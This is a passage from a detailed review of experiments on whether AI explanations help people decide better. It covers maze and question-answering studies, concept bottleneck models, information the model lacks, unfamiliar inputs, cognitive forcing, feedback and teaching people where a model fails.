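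The evidence that explanations help more on harder tasks is weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the drawn path would make no difference on easy mazes and would help on medium ones. They count the result on easy mazes as confirmation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a considerable benefit or harm. They found no benefit on medium mazes. The path clearly helped on hard mazes, but chance could account for the difference between the hard and medium results.

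In the third experiment, 31 people solved hard mazes with explanations that made the AI's mistakes more obvious. For 16 of them, the line stopped where it hit a wall, and for the other 15 it continued in blue. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong answer. This suggests that people will reject an answer once they know it is wrong, although a system that can mark its own mistakes this way could correct them instead.

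The fifth experiment measured how many credits 76 people would give up for an explanation. They repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower offer started at 50, rose when they turned it down and fell when they accepted it. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for written directions, a difference worth roughly 2 cents.

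The first three experiments are not independent, because Vasconcelos and colleagues reused participants' results. For example, all three include the same 85 people who saw drawn paths on hard mazes. The fourth experiment is valuable because it found the benefit on hard mazes again with new people.

The same team had tried the idea before on questions about Wikipedia text, with less success. People read either one paragraph or five, and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The researchers stopped two experiments early because they did not see a large effect. Many participants said they had skimmed the text for key words, so the highlighting probably saved them little effort. This account fits the cost-benefit model, but the researchers came up with it only after seeing the results.

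### Passages that support an answer

A supporting passage should save more effort when people would otherwise have to find it themselves. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, using a model that searches all of Wikipedia to answer factual questions. They asked 525 crowd workers to accept or reject its answers, half of which were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Some heard the answers from a voice assistant, and others read them.

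| What people got with the answer | Correct decisions | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Heard: nothing else | 57.2% | – |
| Heard: the model's confidence | 68.1% | 40% |
| Heard: confidence and a one-sentence summary of the evidence | 71.3% | – |
| Heard: confidence and a sentence from Wikipedia | 75.6% | 34% |
| Heard: confidence and a longer passage | 70.4% | – |
| Read: confidence and a sentence from Wikipedia | 74.7% | 32% |
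| Read: confidence and a longer passage | 77.6% | 30% |

Hearing a sentence of evidence improved people's decisions by 7.5 points over hearing the confidence alone, which is much better than most explanations manage. It also made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The longer passage was the most helpful explanation when people read it, but those who heard it did not do significantly better than those who heard only the confidence. Listening took about 45 seconds per question and reading took 16, so the cost of using the passage may explain the difference. (Nobody read the confidence without evidence, so part of the advantage of the written passages over confidence may come from reading instead of listening.)

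González and colleagues suggest that these explanations worked because they told people something new, unlike highlights in a review. Most people don't know the answers to these questions and have no Wikipedia article in front of them.

People still accepted about a third of the wrong answers. In 60% to 65% of the mistakes, the evidence was plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, the model named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, but its evidence gave only his original name and described him as a Portuguese friar. Another 30% to 35% came from wording that resembled the question. Asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the model answered 30 and quoted a sentence beginning "A total of 30 teams play in the National League". The rest of the sentence mentioned the American League and gave the right answer, 15 teams in each league, but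 many people missed it.

The researchers also removed questions that the model answered correctly but with irrelevant evidence. That made irrelevant evidence a more reliable sign of a wrong answer than it would be in practice. Nobody answered the questions without the model, so the experiment can't show whether people did better with it than they would have alone, although Fok and Weld count the result as complementary performance.

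*What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) studied people who could often answer without help. They played Quizbowl, in which the clues go from hard to easy and players try to answer as early as possible. A computer searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the best match. It could show its top guesses with their scores, passages that supported the best guess, or highlights on the words in the question that matched those passages. The researchers tried every combination of the three on 30 quiz enthusiasts and 30 crowd workers.

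The passages improved the crowd workers' accuracy more than the other two displays did. On a question about Henry David Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three enthusiasts who saw a passage about his refusal to pay a poll tax answered correctly before half of the question had appeared. Among enthusiasts who did not see the passage, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through the question.

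For the enthusiasts, however, the best single display was highlighting, a feature attribution that does not let a person verify an answer. It may have helped by drawing their attention to important clues, and they did not have to look away from the question to use it. Showing the passages as well improved their accuracy further.

With the computer's help, crowd workers answered about as early as the enthusiasts but less accurately, because they also trusted its bad suggestions. Evidence is less useful to people who can't judge whether it supports the answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber compared each display with no help, so part of the passages' benefit may have come from revealing the computer's answer. They also did not compare the players' accuracy with the computer's, so this experiment does not establish complementary performance either.

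### Checking an answer one claim at a time

A concept bottleneck model breaks its answer into smaller claims that a person can check separately. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether this helps. In one experiment, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in another, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them.

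The model based each answer on six concepts, such as whether an email put the reader under time pressure or whether a bird had a striped chest. Some participants could only see which concepts the model had detected, while others could also change them and see whether the answer changed.

| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
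| Answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

If explanations help by enabling verification, the concepts should have helped more with the sparrows. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 90% of them for the birds but only 74% for the emails, where it is partly a matter of opinion whether a message sounds urgent. Checking the concepts also came closer to settling the answer for the birds. Given the correct concepts, the model identified all 59 test birds, compared with 93% of the test emails. (The bird dataset assigns concepts by species, which makes this perfect score less impressive.)

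Some of the results fit this prediction. For sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts but only 5% of the correctly detected ones, compared with 22% and 9% for emails. They were right about 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. For emails, changing a concept made no significant difference to accuracy.

But the concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy on either task compared with the answer alone. They helped most clearly where the account predicts they should help less. When the model misjudged an email, people who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. People who could also change the concepts did not do significantly better on these emails than those who saw only the answer. When the model misjudged a sparrow, neither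 group did significantly better than those who saw only the answer. Each person saw only two wrong answers, so these estimates are rough.

The gains may have been small partly because about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, the rest identified 86% of the sparrows, significantly more than the 79% identified by people who saw only the answer. That comparison is unfair, because people who bother to change concepts are probably more careful in general. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole gain, since leaving out the same kind of people made no comparable difference for emails. But their own estimates weaken this argument, because the exclusion improved results on both tasks. Compared with having no help, the odds of a right answer went from 1.98 to 2.69 times as high for sparrows and from 1.65 to 2.04 times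 as high for emails.

Checking individual concepts can also mislead people, because a model can get a concept wrong and still give the right answer. Participants who could see the sparrow concepts but not change them seemed less likely to accept a right answer when more of the concepts were wrong, though the effect was uncertain. Participants who could change the concepts did not show this tendency, perhaps because they could see that correcting the mistake did not change the answer.

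### When nobody can check the answer

The maze experiments tested the idea under very favourable conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated the AI and drew its paths so that they crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong and never when it was right. Real models can give bad evidence for a right answer or convincing evidence for a wrong one, and the researchers acknowledge that imperfect explanations might work less well.

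Tracing a path through a maze is mechanical, so software could do it, just as software already checks formal proofs. A person is more useful when checking requires judgement, such as deciding whether a passage answers a question, but this kind of checking takes more effort and people make more mistakes.

For many important decisions, nobody can check the answer at the time. A judge can confirm that a model used a defendant's correct age and criminal record, but no explanation can show whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld compare this with a finding by the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis that a group solving a maths problem needed only one member with the right answer, because that person could demonstrate it to the others. Nobody can demonstrate the answer to a question of judgement in this way, however good their reasons are.

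People can also improve such decisions without verifying the answer, by using information the model lacks. A loan officer who knows that an applicant has just lost their job has good reason to doubt a prediction made without that information, even though neither the officer nor the model can predict with certainty whether the applicant will repay.

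## Human knowledge the model lacks, and unfamiliar inputs

The loan officer can correct the prediction because they have information the model lacks. People who have the same information as a model can also correct its predictions if they interpret that information better. Someone with neither advantage can only guess when to overrule the model.

Either advantage should make some of their mistakes different from the model's. Suppose a person working alone is right on 70 of 100 cases and a model is right on 80. Their errors might be nested, so that the person gets every case wrong that the model gets wrong:

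| Nested errors | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 0 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 20 |

Or their errors might be independent:

| Independent errors | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

With nested errors, the model is right in all 10 cases where only one of the two, person or model, is right. An explanation could persuade the person to accept the model's answer in those cases, which would raise their accuracy to the model's 80%. To do better, they would have to notice a model error that they had also made.

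If their errors are independent, exactly one of the two is right in 38 cases, the model in 24 and the person in 14. Overruling the model in just those 14 would give 94% accuracy. But a person who can't identify them and overrules the model in a random half of the 38 will get only 75 cases right (the 56 where both are right, plus 12 and 7). To beat the model, the person has to decide more than 24 of the 38 correctly, or about 63%, and an explanation would need to help them do that.

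### Facts only the person has

*Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* (1993) proposed that whether people or statistical models predict better depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) treat such differences in information, along with differences in capability, as the two main sources of complementary performance. In their study of real-estate appraisal, people achieved complementary performance by using contextual information that the AI lacked.

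A private fact helps only if it changes the best answer, which marital status rarely did in Zhang and colleagues' income task.

People also have to combine what they know with the model's prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, tested this with professional radiologists. Contextual information improved their performance, but AI predictions did not always help. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

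The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, then sees a shadow on an X-ray that makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour. The AI also reports odds of 3 to 1. If the two judgements were independent, the doctor could multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, a 90% chance of disease. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, the chance is still only 75%.

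An explanation might prevent this by showing that the AI relied on the shadow. It might also show the loan officer that the model had no information about the applicant's job, although a plain list of the model's inputs would do that too. Agarwal and colleagues studied the effects of predictions and context, so their results don't show whether explanations would help.

Liu and Steyvers, in *Combining Human and AI Strengths in Object Counting under Information Asymmetry*, propose a probabilistic method for combining human and AI predictions, rather than leaving this to the person. The method takes into account the quality of the information each had. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, study people who choose which cases to hand over to an AI.

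### Why an explanation needs a knowledgeable reader

People who have no facts beyond what the model has can add only their judgement. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that explanations are useless for catching errors unless people have some intuition about the task. By intuition they mean any relevant knowledge or belief, such as knowing what words mean or expecting education to raise income.

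They treat the model as a function g that approximates the true rule f. For an input X, the prediction is g(X) and the right answer is f(X). LIME, SHAP and most counterfactual methods compute their explanations from g. Given X and g, the explanation adds no information about f(X). It can help people predict g(X) when they can't see it. But people who can see the prediction and know nothing about the task do best to follow it, with or without an explanation.

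Chen, Feng and colleagues conclude that complementary performance is impossible without task-specific intuition, except in tasks where people already know the right answer. They give the example of an alien who understands no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the article is really about sport.

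Together with Guo, Ustun and Hullman's proof about ideal reasoners, this argument suggests that the people who can benefit from an explanation are those who know something useful about the task but would not have applied it otherwise.

The proof assumes that the prediction is the best answer the model can give. This assumption seems reasonable, but the claim about recognising errors may be too strong. If an explanation shows that the evidence for a prediction was evenly balanced, even the alien could learn to treat that prediction as less reliable. But the alien would still have no better answer to give, so the conclusion about complementary performance would stand.

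Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two ways intuition could help people spot errors. People can judge **relevance**, for example by objecting that race should not affect a prediction about reoffending. They can also judge **mechanism**, for example by objecting when a model predicts that more education makes someone more likely to reoffend.

An explanation can also teach people something new about the task. In one set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake, because the fakes were all about Chicago hotels and people who invent a review are less likely to mention a specific street or neighbourhood. A reader who works this out can apply the idea to other reviews, but someone who sees only the highlighted word may find it odd and reject a sound prediction.

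To test how intuition affects agreement with a model, the researchers asked 242 people to use a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. A simulated model gave its prediction and highlighted one of the two features. Some participants saw the features named only as "feature A" and "feature B". They agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for participants who saw the real names.

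The comparison that best isolates the effect of the explanation used the 70 people who believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. They saw the same prediction for the same kind of person with different highlights. For example, the model predicted a high income for a young person with a master's degree. People agreed with predictions like this 91% of the time when the model highlighted education and 84% of the time when it highlighted age.

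So people check explanations against their beliefs, though the effect was modest. Two other comparisons gave much larger differences, with agreement falling to about 25%, but there the predictions themselves contradicted people's expectations, so people would probably have disagreed without any explanation. The experiment also measured agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show whether people's intuitions helped them reject incorrect predictions.

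### How people decide to overrule a model

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used explanations of an AI's predictions. Half predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed which of five professions a short biography described. Everyone judged 16 cases alone and then again with help from an AI that was right on 10 of them.

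Participants saw feature attributions from LIME for eight of the cases. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar training cases, each with the AI's prediction and the right answer.

Participants overruled the AI for three kinds of reasons:

- **They had a strong view of the answer.** One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver's income because they knew that some drivers earn a lot.
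- **They disagreed with how the AI had used a feature.** One noticed that it had picked up the word "university" in a biography but had missed "adjunct".
- **They saw signs that the AI was unreliable.** The clearest sign was that it had been wrong about both of the similar cases.

The researchers report how often people were right, broken down by whether the AI was right. Combining the two tasks gives these results:

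| | Alone | With feature attributions | Alone | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 73% | 88% | 68% | 88% |
| AI was wrong | 40% | 21% | 49% | 44% |

(There are two "alone" columns because each kind of explanation came with different cases.) When the AI was right, people were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation. When it was wrong, people with feature attributions did much worse than they had done alone, while people with similar cases did only slightly worse. Overall accuracy was about 71% with similar cases and 63% with feature attributions. The AI alone also scored 63%, so only the similar cases led to complementary performance.

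Feature attributions seem to have made people less confident in their first impressions. One participant said the coloured words led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more of the biography. People who switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one often said they had no strong view or that the explanation seemed reasonable. Some found the highlighted words meaningless but followed the AI anyway.

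The similar cases helped mainly by exposing the AI's past mistakes. In 23 of the 78 judgements where the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong about both similar cases. People gave the right answer in 20 of those 23 judgements, but in only 14 of the other 55. In the 130 judgements where the AI was right, it had never been wrong about both similar cases.

This kind of help doesn't require people to understand how the AI works. The right answers for similar cases come from the training data, so they add information about the task that a feature attribution lacks. Chen, Feng and colleagues had recommended including such information, for example by reporting that a model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important word. Similar cases sometimes also taught people what to look for. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, and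 so did the biographies of two professors.

This may also explain why Wang and Yin found no such advantage for example-based explanations. Their examples included only cases the model had predicted correctly, so people never saw its mistakes.

The experiment was small. Most participants were experienced with machine learning and 73% had graduate degrees, so other people might not interpret the signs as well. The researchers also deliberately included many AI mistakes. The AI was wrong on only 19% to 25% of ordinary cases, so two mistakes on similar cases would probably occur less often. The experiment had no prediction-only condition, so some of the harm from feature attributions could have come from seeing the AI's answer.

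Participants were divided about which explanation they preferred. Eleven chose feature attributions, but seven of those eleven had made better decisions with similar cases.

### Inputs unlike the training data

People may have the greatest advantage over a model on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the cases it was trained on. A classifier has to assign even a strange input to one of its predefined classes, and it may do so with high confidence. A person might recognise that the usual patterns don't apply.

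Liu and colleagues tested this by leaving certain kinds of cases out of the models' training data. In one task, people predicted whether a criminal defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Both models were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger defendants were unfamiliar. In the third task, people guessed someone's profession from a biography, and the model was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters.

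Each task had 1,296 participants, who judged 10 familiar cases and 10 unfamiliar ones. The table shows how accurate people and the models were on their own.

| Task | Person, familiar | Model, familiar | Person, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

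All three models were less accurate on the unfamiliar cases, partly because the researchers had chosen the age and length limits that produced the largest drops in accuracy. Young defendants were also harder for people to judge, but short biographies were not.

The researchers compared six groups. One got no help from the model. Two saw its predictions and explanations only during a short training phase, and three also saw them during the test. Static explanations showed which features had raised or lowered the model's prediction. With interactive explanations, people could also change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see whether the prediction changed.

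Every group was less accurate than the model on familiar cases, but the difference was smaller on unfamiliar cases in nearly every group. Five of the twelve groups that judged defendants did slightly better than the model on unfamiliar cases, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Only two of those five groups could see the model's predictions during the test, and one had received no help. In the profession task, every group was still significantly less accurate than the model on unfamiliar cases.

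Bansal and colleagues achieved complementary performance with people and models of similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that similar accuracy isn't enough to achieve it. On unfamiliar defendants in the release task, people and the model were within a point of each other in accuracy, but people who saw the model's predictions still did not clearly outperform the model.

### Separating the effect of explanations from the effect of the shift

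People can catch up with a model on unfamiliar cases because the model gets worse, even when they see no explanations. In the release task, people working without any help went from 7.5 points behind the model on familiar cases to 0.9 points ahead on unfamiliar ones. In the profession task, they went from 20.6 points behind to 8.2 points behind.

To find out whether explanations are especially useful on unfamiliar inputs, researchers need a prediction-only condition for both kinds of case. Suppose an experiment gave these results:

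| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80% | 60% |
| Person with prediction only | 77% | 63% |
| Person with prediction and explanation | 78% | 64% |

People with explanations beat the model by 4 points on unfamiliar cases, but the explanations added only 1 point, as they did on familiar cases. Liu and colleagues had no prediction-only condition, so we can't tell from their experiment what explanations added for either kind of case.

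It also gives little evidence that people noticed the shift. In both defendant tasks, people tended to agree with the model less often on unfamiliar cases, and in the release task they were also less likely to agree when it was wrong. But the same pattern appeared among people who never saw the model's predictions, so it may not reflect suspicion of the model. Their own answers matched the model's less often when the defendants were young.

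In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on unfamiliar cases, even though it was less accurate on them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short biographies made people less sure of their own answers. The extra agreement happened to help, because people accepted more of the model's right answers but not significantly more of its wrong ones.

In these experiments, people had to recognise unfamiliar cases for themselves. Liu and colleagues mention that Chiang and Yin were studying how people rely on a model when they know that the data have shifted.

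Interactive explanations, which let people experiment with the model, also did no better than static ones at improving accuracy or helping people reject wrong predictions. But in the two defendant tasks, people who had interactive explanations during the test were more likely to call the model's help useful.

Interactive explanations may have reinforced people's biases. In the release task, people who used them were more likely to name age as an important influence on their decisions and less likely to name previous convictions, which predicted the outcome better. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex. This analysis was exploratory, and race correlated with reoffending in those data, so people who relied on it were not necessarily misreading them.

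People's intuitions could also lead them to reject real patterns. In a pilot study, one participant questioned why the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest that defendants facing serious charges may behave more carefully because they have more to lose. The explanation showed the participant the pattern without this possible reason for it.

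Liu and colleagues propose telling people how similar each case is to the training data. This would let a person know that the training data included no defendants under 25, which the model's weight on age does not reveal. Chapagai and colleagues' tests of X-ray models at new hospitals suggest that heatmaps may not provide this warning either.

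## Attention, training and feedback

Explanations, like warnings that a case is unlike the training data, help only if people read them and think about them. Some researchers have therefore kept the explanations the same and changed the procedure for using them, or trained the people who use them.

### Cognitive forcing

A **cognitive forcing function** is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). For example, a hospital might require doctors to consider a second diagnosis before they accept the first. In the cost-benefit model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a good explanation makes it easier to check the AI's prediction. A forcing function instead makes people put in some effort whether or not it seems worthwhile.

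In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds of forcing on 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something that tasted similar but had fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, showing how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the meals, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Participants could detect this error by comparing the AI's list with the photograph and noticing that, for example, the rice was not on the list.

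Some participants worked without the AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. The rest had one of these forcing functions:

- **Update:** they decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** they saw the suggestion after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

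| | No AI | Suggestion straight away | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, and none of the three kinds was clearly better than the others. But people with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

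Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which suggests that it also made people reject good advice. Buçinca and colleagues do not report accuracy for just the meals the AI got right, but their averages imply that it fell from about 72% to 67%. Those meals were three times as common as the meals the AI got wrong, so the 5-point loss cancels most of the 19-point gain on the latter.

People did best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted least, although this is a correlation. On average, the dislike of forcing was mild. Participants rated forcing as more complex, but they were only slightly less willing to use the system often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and this difference could be due to chance. The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

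Buçinca and colleagues conclude that these people also benefited most. Their acceptance of wrong ingredients fell from 77% to 57%, while other people's fell from 50% to 37%. However, the share of right answers on those meals rose by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among the others. The researchers tested each group separately, which doesn't establish that one gained more than the other.

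Deciding first does not reliably reduce overreliance on AI, and Spillner and colleagues found that it increased overreliance. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetics before they saw an AI's answer. On the questions the AI got wrong, 203 of their first answers were right, but they changed 94 of these to wrong ones. Reflection questions about the AI's suggestion did not significantly improve accuracy, although only 18 people saw them. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that cognitive forcing can make people more inclined to follow automated advice.

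### Explanations without the answer

Cognitive forcing might help because people study the explanation more carefully, or because they rely more on what they already know. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) measured what people learned as a sign of careful study.

Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each nutritional fact (for example, that avocados are a significant source of fat) was relevant to three questions, one before the AI helped, one with its help and one afterwards. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that participants achieved. Someone who went from 60% right before the help to 70% afterwards would score (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25.

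Each of the three experiments tested one kind of AI help. For comparison, participants answered other questions without the AI and then learned whether they were right and, in some cases, the relevant fact.

| Kind of AI help | Learning with the AI | Learning when told right or wrong | Learning when also told the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after the person's own decision | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
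| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's decisions while the help was available. But only those who had to work out for themselves which meal the explanation favoured learned more than people did from being told whether their answers were right or wrong. The researchers repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result. People who decided before seeing the AI's help showed no extra learning, so Gajos and Mamykina suggest that deciding first may reduce overreliance by making people trust their own knowledge, without making them think harder about the explanation.

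The AI was always right, so the experiments can't show whether leaving out the recommendation helps people catch errors. A false explanation could mislead people even without a recommendation. The method also requires explanations that contain information useful for the decision. When Carton and colleagues showed people highlighted comments without the model's prediction, the highlights did not improve accuracy.

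### Differences between people

Some people accept wrong advice much more often than others. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had 316 people choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. The researchers counted following an inferior or wrong recommendation as overreliance. Half of the participants saw timers meant to make them hurry.

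| Overreliance | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Person decides first | 36% | 44% |

Deciding first clearly reduced overreliance under time pressure but made no significant difference without it. But under pressure, people who decided first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41 and were about equally accurate. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, those who had worked against a timer kept working quickly after it was removed, so habits formed under time pressure may persist.

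Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied on the AI more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. Only the half who overrelied least were more accurate than both the AI and people working alone. This is partly true by definition, because accepting wrong answers lowers accuracy, but the pattern mostly held when the researchers grouped people by how much they overrelied in the first ten minutes and measured their accuracy in the next ten.

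None of the personality traits measured, including need for cognition, significantly predicted who would overrely. A system might therefore have to observe people doing the task before adapting to them. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, overreliers were right 70% of the time when they decided first and 55% when they saw the advice first. For the others, deciding first mainly took longer. But it is unclear whether someone who overrelies for 20 minutes on one kind of puzzle would also do so at work.

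People can also rely on an AI too little because they overrate themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people two sets of six logic questions, with an AI that was right on four in each set. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answers. After each set, they estimated how many they had got right. On the first set, when the AI disagreed with them, people who overestimated their score switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who estimated accurately. The overestimators also got fewer questions right, 45% compared with 61%.

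This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of overconfidence. Suppose everyone guesses that they got four questions right. Those who got two right are then classed as overestimating and those who got six right as underestimating, even though all were equally confident. Rejecting the AI's good advice also lowers a person's score, which makes them more likely to be classed as an overestimator.

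Between the two sets, about half of the participants got a tutorial that explained the correct answers to four other questions. Among those who had misjudged their score on the first set, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. Overestimators' accuracy did not change significantly, going from 46% to 51%, while underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He et al. suggest that the tutorial made underestimators overconfident or discouraged them from relying on the AI by showing its mistakes.

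Chance is another likely explanation, because people who score unusually well on six questions tend to do worse on the next six anyway. On the second set as a whole, accuracy did not differ significantly between people who had the tutorial and people who had not. Highlighting the parts of the text that influenced the AI's prediction made no significant difference either.

### Learning from the right answer

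Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a heatmap that marks punctuation when the model is wrong. It would teach people to distrust those predictions only if they found out which ones were wrong, and most experiments don't tell them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports a reanalysis in which explanations did better in experiments that gave people the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had combined gave people feedback during the main task.

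The table compares the performance of people and AI together with that of the better of the two alone, in Hedges' g with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean the combination did better.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

Only the negative result for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero, but the difference of about 0.6 between explanations with and without feedback is large. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

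That conclusion is too strong, because researchers did not assign feedback at random in any of the 74 studies. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that made it easier for people working with the AI to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone (complementary performance). Bansal and colleagues' study was one of five that combined explanations with feedback. Its models were about as accurate as people, and its participants achieved complementary performance even without explanations.

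Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, accounting for one other feature of the studies at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But with so few studies, these checks can't rule out every alternative. A better test would randomly assign people to get feedback, explanations, both or neither, all with the same task and model.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a similar design in their experiment on predicting a model's behaviour, and only the feedback helped people predict it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people received feedback after every question, but explanations still made them less accurate when the model was wrong in two of the three tasks.

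The reanalysis could also underestimate the value of feedback, because most studies report only an average over the whole session, which includes decisions people made before they had time to learn.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Researchers can describe a model's weaknesses to people in advance, instead of letting them discover those weaknesses one mistake at a time. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5-turbo, an early chatbot model, on multiple-choice exam questions. These descriptions did not make people more accurate when they worked with the model.

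Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, point out that the accuracy of people's answers may not show what they have learned about a model. Someone may know that a model is bad at algebra but be unable to solve an equation themselves. The researchers therefore used the same lessons but asked people whether they would use the AI for each question, and checked whether the model had got it right.

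After the lessons, 18 of 20 participants were better at anticipating the model's errors, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). But they answered the same 20 questions before and after, and no comparison group went without lessons, so repeating the questions may itself have improved their scores. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The team first tried crowd workers, but trusted only two of the six to have understood the instructions.

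The lessons also misled people on some subjects:

| Subject of the question | Errors anticipated correctly before | Errors anticipated correctly after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The figures for each subject are rough because the 20 questions were spread over so many subjects. Stringham and colleagues think people did worse where they applied a lesson to questions it didn't fit. People who are taught where a model is weak still have to decide which questions the lesson covers.

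The researchers propose two measures for choosing what to teach. A group's coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in it, and its error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. A group such as "difficult problems" might cover most errors but include too many right answers to be a useful warning. The researchers looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong at least one time in three.

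### Outside the laboratory

Cognitive forcing can work in any job, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But it takes time, and people who find it tiresome may rush through it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving it for the few cases where it is most likely to improve the decision. Choosing those cases requires some idea of when the model is likely to be wrong, and the model's confidence may not be a reliable guide.

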